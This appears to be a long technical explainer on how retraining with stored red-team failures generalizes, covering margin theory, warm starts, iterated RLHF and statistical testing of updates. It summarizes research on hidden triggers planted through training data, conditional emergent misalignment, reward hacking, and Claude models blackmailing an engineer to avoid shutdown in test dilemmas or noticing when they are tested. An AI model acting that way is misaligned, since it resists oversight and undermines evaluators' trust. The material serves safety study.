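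Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, prove that with a small ε, Adam first nearly maximizes a different margin from gradient descent's, one that measures the weights by their largest entry instead of their length. It turns towards gradient descent's solution only much later. If the step size shrinks as 1/√t, Adam's steps start to resemble gradient descent's after a number of iterations that grows as the square of ln(1/ε), but getting noticeably closer to gradient descent's margin takes a far larger number, which grows as a power of 1/ε.

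This late change can make the classifier better or worse on new examples, depending on the data, even though it labels the training examples correctly throughout. A larger margin therefore doesn't guarantee better answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that classical theory gives a reason to expect a larger margin to help on average, but whether it helps in the worked example still depends on the missing label.

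### How far a patched classifier can be from the best margin

Evron and colleagues prove that if a patched classifier fits every batch, its weights are at most twice as long as w*, the smallest weights that fit every batch. The weights start at zero, a distance of ‖w*‖ from w*, and no patch can increase that distance, as explained earlier, so their length is at most 2‖w*‖. The classifier's margin is therefore at least half the maximum. In the example, its weights are only 1.15 times as long as w*.

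Since w* is also the fitting point closest to zero, the angle between the two solutions can't exceed 45°, so the two classifiers can disagree on at most a quarter of all input directions. These limits apply to linear classifiers that start from zero and use the same weak penalty in every round on moving away from the previous weights. Evron and colleagues give a sequence of tasks in which strengthening the penalty from round to round violates the factor-of-two bound.

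A different kind of patching does reach the maximum margin. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) study a learner that trains on one batch at a time, taking a fixed number of gradient steps on each with no penalty. If the batches keep returning, in a fixed cycle or in random order, and the steps are small enough, the weights approach the maximum-margin direction for all the batches together.

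The results differ because only one of the two learners stops updating once it fits every failure. The patches that Evron and colleagues analyse stop once the newest batch reaches a score of 1, so weights that already fit every failure no longer change. In the example, returning to the first failure leaves the weights at (1.24, 0.32), because that failure already scores 1.24. The learner that Jung and colleagues study has no such stopping point, because raising the scores always lowers the logistic loss a little further. Every return visit raises the scores, and the failures with the lowest scores have the largest effect on the update. The weights grow without limit while the effect of early patches stays bounded, so those patches have less and less influence on the weights' direction.

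Jung and colleagues compare the two procedures on a three-weight example in which every label is +1. One batch is {(1, 1, 0), (1, −2, 1)} and the other is {(1, 0, 1), (1, 1, −2)}. The maximum-margin direction for all four examples is (1, 0, 0). Repeated gradient descent approaches this direction, while the projection procedure ends at (12/11, 1/11, 1/11), which fits all four examples but with a margin of 0.91 instead of 1. They also show that when no weights fit all the batches, cycling through them with suitably small steps approaches the weights that minimize the total loss.

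This adds to the case for replay, but the direction converges slowly, so a developer can infer little from the theorem about a model after five or ten updates.

### Neural networks

Part of this theory extends to homogeneous neural networks, where multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2019 result by Lyu and Li that any direction the weights approach under gradient descent satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum margin. A network can satisfy these conditions without having the largest possible margin, so the result narrows down the possible solutions without determining a unique one.

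In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large image networks can fit even labels assigned at random, so a perfect fit to the training data is not evidence that a network has learned a useful rule. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem, underspecification, in which different models do equally well on the usual training and test data. They found that such models could behave differently in stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose particular weaknesses.

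In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed that two networks can learn the same examples but generalize from them differently. They took a small network that could already recognize handwritten digits and trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the wrong label, 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. In a second version, they added 9,000 ordinary images of 0 to 4 with the correct labels.

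Both networks labelled new images of 0 to 4 with the patch as 7 almost every time. They differed on 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch, a combination that was never in the training data. The network trained without the ordinary images labelled 9.8% of these as 7, and the network trained with them labelled 60.5% as 7. Without the ordinary images, either the digit or the patch could account for the wrong labels. The ordinary images showed that 0 to 4 without the patch were not 7s, which left the patch as the explanation. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead of the ordinary images of 0 to 4 lowered the rate to 6.2%, so the larger amount of data doesn't explain the increase.

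### How other training data changes what a model learns from a failure

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists to the training data that the unmodified model had written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

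An experiment closer to safety training used examples of an assistant exploiting flaws in how a task was graded, under a system prompt that asked it only to satisfy the grading script. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions under the same prompt. After training on 970 such examples, it gave misaligned answers (ones that a judge model rated as harmful or hostile to people, for instance) 6.7% of the time, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 examples were of this kind and the rest were ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the grading-script prompt and 4.5% under the normal one. The model had seen fewer bad examples but had learned to associate them with the unusual prompt.

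To explain this, Clarke and colleagues use a regression model in which training can attribute a behaviour either to the task or to a trigger, such as the name Michael. The share of the behaviour that appears on new prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of examples with the trigger and n_c the number of clean examples, which lack it. The similarity q runs from 0, for clean examples of an unrelated kind, to 1, for clean examples of the same task. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 trigger examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 0.76 if they are of the same task, but leaves it at 0.03 if they are unrelated (q = 0).

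The experiments mostly fit this pattern. In the grading experiment, replacing the ordinary answers with mathematics problems gave a rate of 6.0%, and replacing them with general instructions gave 9.7%. The optimizer, which the formula leaves out, also mattered. With plain gradient steps instead of a version of Adam, the model trained on number lists never answered in German. In another experiment, the researchers paired the name Michael with obsolete bird names. With the Adam variant and contrasting examples, the model adopted a 19th-century manner mainly for Michael, but with plain gradient steps it did so regardless of the name.

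Stored failures can be ambiguous in the same way. In the identity-theft example, each one combines a criminal request with a disguise, such as a novel scene. Fine-tuning on the novel scene alone doesn't show whether the model should refuse the crime, the fiction, or only the two together. Full retraining with ordinary data usually includes harmless fiction that the model should write, so the crime explains the refusal better than the fiction does. The two procedures can therefore teach different rules from the same failure.

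Contrasting data can also point to the wrong feature. If one red team starts all its prompts with the same phrase and that phrase never appears in the ordinary data, the model may learn to refuse only when the phrase is present. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing features that reveal the data's source before mixing it, but they haven't tested this. They also didn't study refusals, and most of their experiments used two small language models, so the size of the effect in safety training is unknown.

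### Rewordings and new tasks

In the simplest case, two models that fit every collected failure respond differently when a collected request is reworded. Addepalli, Yerram and Suggala (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, began with harmful questions that safety-trained models refused. They had a model without safety training answer these questions, then had a language model write new questions that would naturally lead to the same answers. Safety-trained models, including GPT-4, gave harmful answers to some of the new questions, even though these were not worded to get around a refusal.

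The training method affects how well a fix carries over. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compares imitating written solutions with reinforcement learning as ways to train a model on programming problems. Both made the model much less likely to choose the wrong kind of algorithm for the original problems. When the model had to solve the same problems in a different programming language, its programs failed to compile 17.6% of the time after imitation and 5.5% after reinforcement learning. These were coding errors rather than safety failures, but they show that two methods can both succeed on the original problems and still differ greatly when the task changes.

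Safe behaviour may also be harder to transfer to new tasks than unsafe behaviour. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. In simulated drone flights, the training error was 0.1 for both kinds of teacher. For language-model agents doing customer-management work, it was 1.38 with the safe teacher and 1.00 with the unsafe one, though the spreads between runs overlapped. On new tasks, models trained by safe teachers matched their teachers considerably less closely than models trained by unsafe teachers did.

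A repair can leave the original fault in place under particular conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that began to give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions after learning to write insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They further trained one such model, based on GPT-4o, on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, as in code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

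The gap was much larger when the training data mixed the insecure code with good chat examples from the start. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time when asked for a Python string. A developer who checked only the standard questions would have seen almost no difference between this model and the original GPT-4o.

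### Whether a larger store solves the problem

Collecting more failures shrinks the set of models that fit, so the remaining ones should agree more often. In the worked example, if someone labels the unseen input (−0.4, 1) as +1 and adds it to the store, the range of weight directions that fit shrinks from 127° to 68°, and the share of input directions with a settled label rises from 30% to 62%.

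However, the new failures have to include inputs on which the models differ. Suppose the inputs have a third feature that is zero in every stored failure. The third weight then has no effect on any stored score, so it can take any value, no matter how many such failures are stored. For a chat model, the third feature might be a language that nobody on the red team speaks, or access to a tool that the team never tested.

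Anthropic met this problem when it tried to stop its Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate of harmful actions in the test dilemmas only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

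A low rate in these dilemmas didn't mean that the model behaved well in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Those models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training dilemmas. But in the controlled experiments too, training on similar dilemmas improved behaviour less in a broader set of tests than in the dilemmas themselves.

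Adding more failures to the training set can also make the developer's tests less useful. The LessWrong post *broadening the training set for alignment* proposes training on a wider range of situations. One reply argues that Anthropic did much the same with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the model became better at noticing when it was being tested. A forum comment is weak evidence for that effect, but Kutasov and colleagues confirm the more general problem, warning that training on scenarios close to a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

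### When a few examples are enough

Training doesn't choose at random among the models that fit the store, so the number of such models may not be what matters. Soudry and colleagues point out that most of the solutions that fit a large network's training data would do badly on new data, yet gradient descent often finds one that does well. If the training method's bias toward certain models is helpful, a small store can be enough to teach a general rule.

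Kutasov and colleagues found a dataset with this effect. In it, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice, whereas in the test dilemmas the assistant itself has to act. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced harmful actions in the tests about as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on the advice data also did better in a broader assessment of its behaviour. These results depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of harmful actions was 19% instead of about 1%.

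*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with reinforcement learning. The OpenAI researchers supplemented ordinary training with a small share of conversations designed to reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction. Their model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and of exploiting flawed rewards, than a model given the same amount of training without these conversations. Using only conversations about health also improved results on tests unrelated to health, and leaving out conversations about health and science still improved results on health tests.

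These results are good evidence that fixes can generalize well beyond the training examples. They don't show that fixes for stored jailbreaks will generalize as well, since both teams designed their data to teach general principles, whereas a failure store contains whatever the red team happened to find. A developer could borrow from this approach by storing answers that explain why a request is harmful, rather than bare refusals.

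Bad examples also do more harm when a model generalizes broadly from a few examples. The models that learned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers about other subjects, although their training data contained only code. In such a model, a wrong label in the failure store can affect answers to far more than the prompt it belongs to.

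## Choosing the starting weights

A developer who finds a wrong label in the failure store might delete the entry and retrain on the rest. If this run starts from the last model's weights, the deleted label can still affect the new model's answers, even though the run never uses it.

### The same data from two starting points

Linear regression predicts a number, w·x, for each input x, and training reduces the squared difference between the prediction and the stored answer. If the store holds only the input (1, 1) with the answer 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit it exactly.

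Gradient descent ends at the weights that fit the store and are nearest to its starting point. Each step adds a multiple of the input to the weights. Since the input is (1, 1), both weights change by the same amount, and the difference between them doesn't change. From (0, 0), training ends at (0.5, 0.5). From (1, −1), where the prediction is also 0, training adds 0.5 to each weight and ends at (1.5, −0.5). Both models fit the store perfectly, but for the unseen input (0, 1), the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts −0.5.

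The same thing happens in any linear regression with more weights than examples. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that if gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it is the one closest to the starting weights, whatever the step size and even if each step uses only a random part of the data. This is because every step is a combination of the training inputs, so training can't change the weights in a direction perpendicular to all of them. *Direction Matters* (2020) also gives this explanation.

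With a warm start, correcting a bad label is safer than deleting it. Suppose the start (1, −1) came from an earlier round, in which the store held the input (1, −1) with the answer 2. The developer later learns that the right answer was 0 and deletes the entry. Training the last model on the remaining example gives (1.5, −0.5), which still predicts 2 for the deleted input. A fresh start from (0, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), which predicts 0. If the developer had corrected the entry to 0 instead, both starts would have ended at (0.5, 0.5).

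With logistic loss and a store that a linear classifier can fit, the starting weights eventually stop mattering, because the maximum-margin result of Soudry and colleagues holds from any start. But this can take a very long time. Take the input (1, 1) again, now with the label +1, and a step size of 1. Starting from either (1, −1) or (10, −10), the classifier needs only one step to label this input correctly. The score on (0, 1) turns positive after four steps from (1, −1), but stays negative for about 240 million steps from (10, −10). A developer who stops once every stored label is right would therefore keep the answer that the starting weights gave on (0, 1).

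### Training on half the data first

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested the effect of the start on image classifiers. They trained a network on half of the training images until it converged, and then trained it on all of them. For comparison, they trained a second network on all the images from random weights. Both runs ended with the same data, so this is warm starting with full replay against full retraining. The table gives accuracy on images that neither network had trained on, in percent:

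| Images | Model and optimizer | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, plain gradient steps | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression, plain gradient steps | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| House numbers | ResNet, Adam | 93.6 | 93.5 |

The ResNet, an 18-layer image network, fitted its training images equally well from either start, so training accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, lost less than a point on CIFAR-10. The ResNet trained with Adam also lost little on house numbers, an easier task. All the accuracies are lower than these networks usually reach because Ash and Adams left out common aids such as training on altered copies of the images.

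The gap was larger when the first run had a smaller share of the data. When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time and trained on everything so far, the warm-started network trained much faster in each round, but over many rounds it fell further and further behind the restarted one. Even a few passes through half of the images did some damage.

Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so training had in effect discarded the first run. Three kinds of regularization, including a penalty on large weights, helped both warm-started and fresh networks but did not close the gap between them.

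### Shrink and perturb

Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes the weights once, before each new round. It multiplies every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise:

new start = λ · (last weights) + noise

This is an ordinary warm start when λ = 1 and no noise is added, and a random start when λ = 0. In the experiment with 1,000 new images per round, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as restarting from random weights and took much less time. Some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than restarting.

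Ash and Adams explain this by the size of the gradients. After the first run, the network already fits the old examples, so their gradients are small and the new examples dominate the next updates. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident, so the old examples affect the updates again. In a simple network with three layers and no constant terms, multiplying all the weights by 0.6 multiplies the output scores by 0.6³, or about 0.22, without changing which label has the highest score.

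Suppose an old example has a score of 10 and a new, misclassified one has a score of −2. Under the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the network's output is about 19,000 times as large for the new example as for the old one. After shrinking, the scores are 2.16 and −0.43, and the ratio falls to about six. Adding noise alone could also balance the gradients, but it damages what the network has learned, makes training take far longer and doesn't fully close the gap.

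### Image networks since 2024

Later researchers usually call this problem loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as being worse than a randomly initialized network at reducing the training loss, and notes that the decline need not be permanent. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) distinguishes the ability to fit new training data from the ability to do well on unseen data. The warm-started ResNets had lost only the second ability, which makes the problem easy to miss.

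The original result has held up in later tests, with some variation. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the test, training on half the data and then all of it. Penalties on the weights were enough to beat a fresh start in most of the small networks. They gave no advantage in a larger network, VGG-16, though shrink and perturb sometimes beat a fresh start there. According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the data change gradually. A failure store could change gradually or abruptly, since one round may add variations on a known jailbreak and the next a new kind of attack.

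A fresh start also needs the old data. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, measured how much. Their network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in ten rounds, with ten new classes in each, while they varied the share of old images that it could train on again. They compared a fresh start in every round, continuing from the last network, and their own method, which continues from the last network but moves the less important weights halfway back to their values from the previous round and then averages the weights over the rest of training. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

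| Share of old data kept | Fresh start | Last network | Last network, partial reset and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 46.15 | 48.63 | 52.16 |
| 20% | 64.73 | 66.11 | 67.25 |
| 40% | 69.96 | 71.60 | 74.49 |
| 60% | 76.02 | 73.29 | 75.97 |
| 80% | 78.94 | 75.71 | 77.71 |

With 40% of the old data or less, continuing from the last network's weights beat restarting, because those weights held information from images that were no longer available. With 60% or more, restarting beat ordinary continuing. Developers therefore have a reason to continue from the last model if they have kept only a sample of the old failures, and to restart if they have kept nearly all of them. The crossover point will differ for correcting mistakes, which is a different task from learning new classes. Dai and colleagues also found that the better starting point varied, even when every attack was still available.

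### Pretrained language models

For language models, starting from random weights can be much worse than starting from trained ones. In *FIRE*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-style model of about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then on a mixture of Wikipedia and other web text. Resetting the model to random weights before the second phase gave worse results than continuing from the trained weights, although a full reset had often helped in their image experiments. The benefit of continuing shrank when the first phase lasted longer.

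Shrink and perturb, which shrinks the old weights and adds noise, beat both of these starts. The researchers' own method, FIRE, did better still. It replaces each weight matrix with approximately the nearest matrix whose columns all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. This keeps the new start close to the old weights while making further training easier. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports that shrink and perturb also helps when developers use a small language model's weights to start a larger one.

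Language models lose some ability to learn after long training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. At intervals they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell. At first, most of the models learned Vietnamese faster as the cycles continued. Later, all eight began to learn it more slowly.

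The decline began after about 30 billion tokens in the smallest model, with 5 million parameters, and after 590 billion in the largest, with 314 million. (These sizes leave out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors.) The fitted relationship is

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling the size of the model thus delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about 9 trillion tokens, but this is more than 20 times the size of the largest model tested. Abrupt changes of language were not the only cause, because the three smaller models that also trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages declined too.

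Safety updates are tiny on this scale. The 314-million-parameter model could have gone through almost 200,000 updates of 3 million tokens, the size of Anthropic's dataset of ethical advice, before reaching 590 billion tokens. But the number of tokens may not be the right measure, because a failure store is small and narrow and training may go over it many times, whereas these models saw a broad range of text. The effect was also small. In the largest model, the measure of learning speed improved by only a little over 1.5% before it began to worsen.

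These experiments test whether a model can still learn new text. They don't compare two chat models trained on the same stored failures, one starting from a fixed checkpoint and the other from the previous round's weights. A study of reinforcement learning comes closer to that comparison.

### Four rounds of training against a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score responses. The policy, the language model that writes the responses, then trains to earn high scores. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy that trains against it for too long learns to write responses that score well but that people would not prefer, such as needlessly long ones. This problem is called overoptimization. In iterated RLHF, the developer collects new comparisons of the latest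 policy's responses, trains a new reward model and trains the policy again. Responses that the old reward model scored too highly thus become training data for the next one, much like entries in a failure store.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In place of human judges, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled 1,000 comparisons in each round and measured how good the policy's responses really were. Wolf and colleagues ran most configurations with eight different random seeds.

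In each round, the policy trains to increase

r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current policy and a reference policy give to that response, and β scales the penalty for moving away from the reference. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. With β at 0.0001, even a divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points, so the penalty did little to limit overoptimization.

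One test compared three ways of choosing data for the reward model: the newest comparisons only, all comparisons so far, and a sample from every round, with the total size kept constant. The policy restarted each time from the supervised checkpoint, a copy saved after it had learned to imitate example responses but before any reinforcement learning. After four rounds, all three did much better than a single round, where the judge's score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. Using all the comparisons was clearly best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling was only slightly better than using the newest comparisons.

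That small difference suggests that most of the benefit came from having more data. By the fourth round, the reward model that used everything had up to 4,000 comparisons, while the other two had 1,000. Replacing some new comparisons with old ones helped a little, but keeping all the new ones and adding the old ones helped much more. With the small reward models, averaging the scores or weights of models from different rounds did not match using all the data. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores came close.

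Wolf and colleagues also compared three starts for the policy. It could restart from the supervised checkpoint in every round, as Anthropic did in 2022, continue from the last policy, or start from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final weights:

next start = (1 − η) · (previous start) + η · (previous final weights)

Setting η to 1 is the same as continuing from the last policy. With the averaged start, the penalty measures distance from the new start instead of from the supervised checkpoint, so the policy can drift further from that checkpoint in every round.

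Restarting from the supervised checkpoint was the most robust choice. The policy that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and its average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth, even though each round used a new reward model. Its responses had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to reward. Starting from averaged weights gave steady improvement, and more of it with larger reward models, but it could not repair the runs that had overoptimized badly.

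After a bad round, restarting throws away the damaged policy but keeps the comparisons of its responses, so the next reward model can learn to score such responses lower. Continuing training keeps both the comparisons and the damage. But a restarted policy has to relearn everything in each round, which limits how far it can improve. For most methods, the gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth regardless of the choices made.

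Wolf and colleagues tested continuing from the last policy only with sampled comparisons, never with all of them. The fair baseline is the policy that also used sampled comparisons but restarted each time, and it did improve in every round. But a reward model trained on all the data might have prevented the overoptimization in the second round, so the continued policy would have had less to recover from. The models were also very small by current standards. A policy that stops training before it overoptimizes would be a safer start for the next round.

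### Random weights, a fixed checkpoint or the last model

The three possible starts differ in what they carry over from earlier training:

| Start | What it keeps | What it discards | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Nothing | All earlier abilities, fixes and faults | All training data, including pretraining data |
| Fixed checkpoint | Abilities and faults from before the checkpoint | Fixes and faults from later rounds | The whole failure store |
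| Last model | Everything that new training doesn't change | Nothing deliberately | The newest failures, preferably with old ones |

A small image classifier can realistically be retrained from random weights, but a large language model rarely can, because it would first have to learn language again. Developers pretrain these models on a huge amount of general text, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Llama-3-8B, for example, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. A few thousand collected failures can't replace that, so retraining a chat model "from scratch" usually means starting from the pretrained model or a later checkpoint.

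Ash and Adams found something similar when they trained a network on one set of images and then on a different one. Starting from the weights learned on the first set often helped when the second was small, but random weights were frequently better when there was enough new data. They could not predict how much new data random weights would need to be better, or whether they ever would be. A failure store is very small compared with the pretraining data, so starting from the pretrained weights almost certainly helps.

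A fixed checkpoint keeps every fault the model had when the developer saved it. If the supervised data taught the model to refuse harmless questions about crime, each restart from the supervised checkpoint brings that habit back, and training on the stored failures has to correct it again. Restarting from the pretrained model would avoid this if the developer fixed the supervised data first, but the model would keep what it learned in pretraining. In the identity-theft example, it would still have the information needed to write the instructions and would have to learn again when not to write them.

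Some faults in a checkpoint show up only after further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on the same instruction data, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several other tests. Springer and colleagues did not find this effect in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

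To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added random noise of the same size to the weights of each. The noise did more damage to models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A checkpoint pretrained for that long would suffer the same damage in every round of full retraining, however good the failure store was. Smaller updates would reduce the damage but also limit how much the model could learn.

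Pretraining settings also affect how well a model fine-tunes. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which pulls the weights slightly towards zero at each step, then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks, including safety training. Values above the usual 0.1 generally made the models better after fine-tuning, even when they made the pretrained model worse. In a billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with long pretraining, 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. A developer choosing a checkpoint for repeated restarts should therefore compare the candidates after fine-tuning each on the failure store, rather than by their pretraining loss.

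The latest model is the natural starting point when the old data are gone, but its faults are harder to trace because any earlier round could have caused them. If the developer saves a checkpoint after every round, with a list of the data used to train it, they can return to the last checkpoint without the fault and retrain from there on corrected data.

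## Checking an update

Saving a checkpoint after every round helps only if the developer knows how each checkpoint behaves. A sensible order of tests starts with every stored failure, then repeated samples and rewordings of each. The developer can then test failure types kept out of training, harmless requests that resemble failures, and ordinary tasks, before running a new search for failures in the updated model. The early tests take few resources, so an update that fails them need not go through the rest.

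### Stored failures

The developer first sends the updated model every prompt in the failure store. This is a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% on such tests. If a prompt passed before the update and fails after it, the update has caused forgetting. If a prompt has never passed in many attempts, the entry may be faulty.

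The scoring can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing research results. Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed errors in the test and used a less restrictive setup. One error was a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Developers should read some of the responses as well as the scores.

Once a model has trained on the stored failures, a perfect score on them shows only that it handles those prompts correctly. A model that has memorized 300 stored prompts will pass all 300, and so will one that has learned to refuse harmful requests in general. Distinguishing between the two requires testing on prompts from outside the store.

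### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose the developer draws new prompts at random from the kinds of request the model will receive, and keeps them out of training. If the model fails on a share p of such requests, the chance that it passes n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.99%

No failures in 300 cases therefore puts the upper bound near 1%. With no failures in n cases, the bound is about 3/n, an approximation that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives for medical studies in which no patient had a particular side effect. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% takes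 29,956.

The bound is too low if many of the cases are variations on the same prompt. A standard correction divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of variations and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 12 families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 cases count as about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises to a little over 3%. Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate.

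A judge that misses some failures also makes the result look better than it is. If the judge catches 80% of failures, the bound on the true failure rate is about 1.2%.

A perfect score is weaker evidence when the developer uses the same test to choose between several updates. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 cases. If ten candidates all have that failure rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 40%. The developer should use one set of prompts to choose a candidate and another to calculate the bound.

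### Repeated samples and rewordings

If a stored prompt produces a harmful response 1% of the time, a single test will almost always miss the problem, but a user who tries the prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response. Even if 20 responses to a prompt are all harmless, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that many prompts have a small but real chance of producing harmful answers, including jailbreaks that seem to fail. For most of their experiments, they calculated the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of responses. They then used the ten highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a larger one. When they used 900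 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who adapts.

Testing an update on reworded prompts shows whether the fix depends on details that shouldn't matter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured consistency across repeated tries and related prompts. Its 544 questions are easy for people and come in families of four related prompts. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. The models lacked reliability rather than ability, since all five could solve every family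 when one success in several tries was enough.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had got wrong, so the gap would probably be smaller for easy questions in general. The prompts in a failure store are selected in much the same way, but 73% of the wrong answers in the exam involved visual perception, and few of developers' jailbreaks involve it.

For the novel scene about identity theft, a developer could try a film script about the same crime, then a novel scene about a different crime. Small details are worth varying too, because Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one fictional dilemma when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the developer later adds a rewording to the training data, it becomes another stored failure, and the developer has to replace it in the test with a new one.

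### Failure types kept out of training

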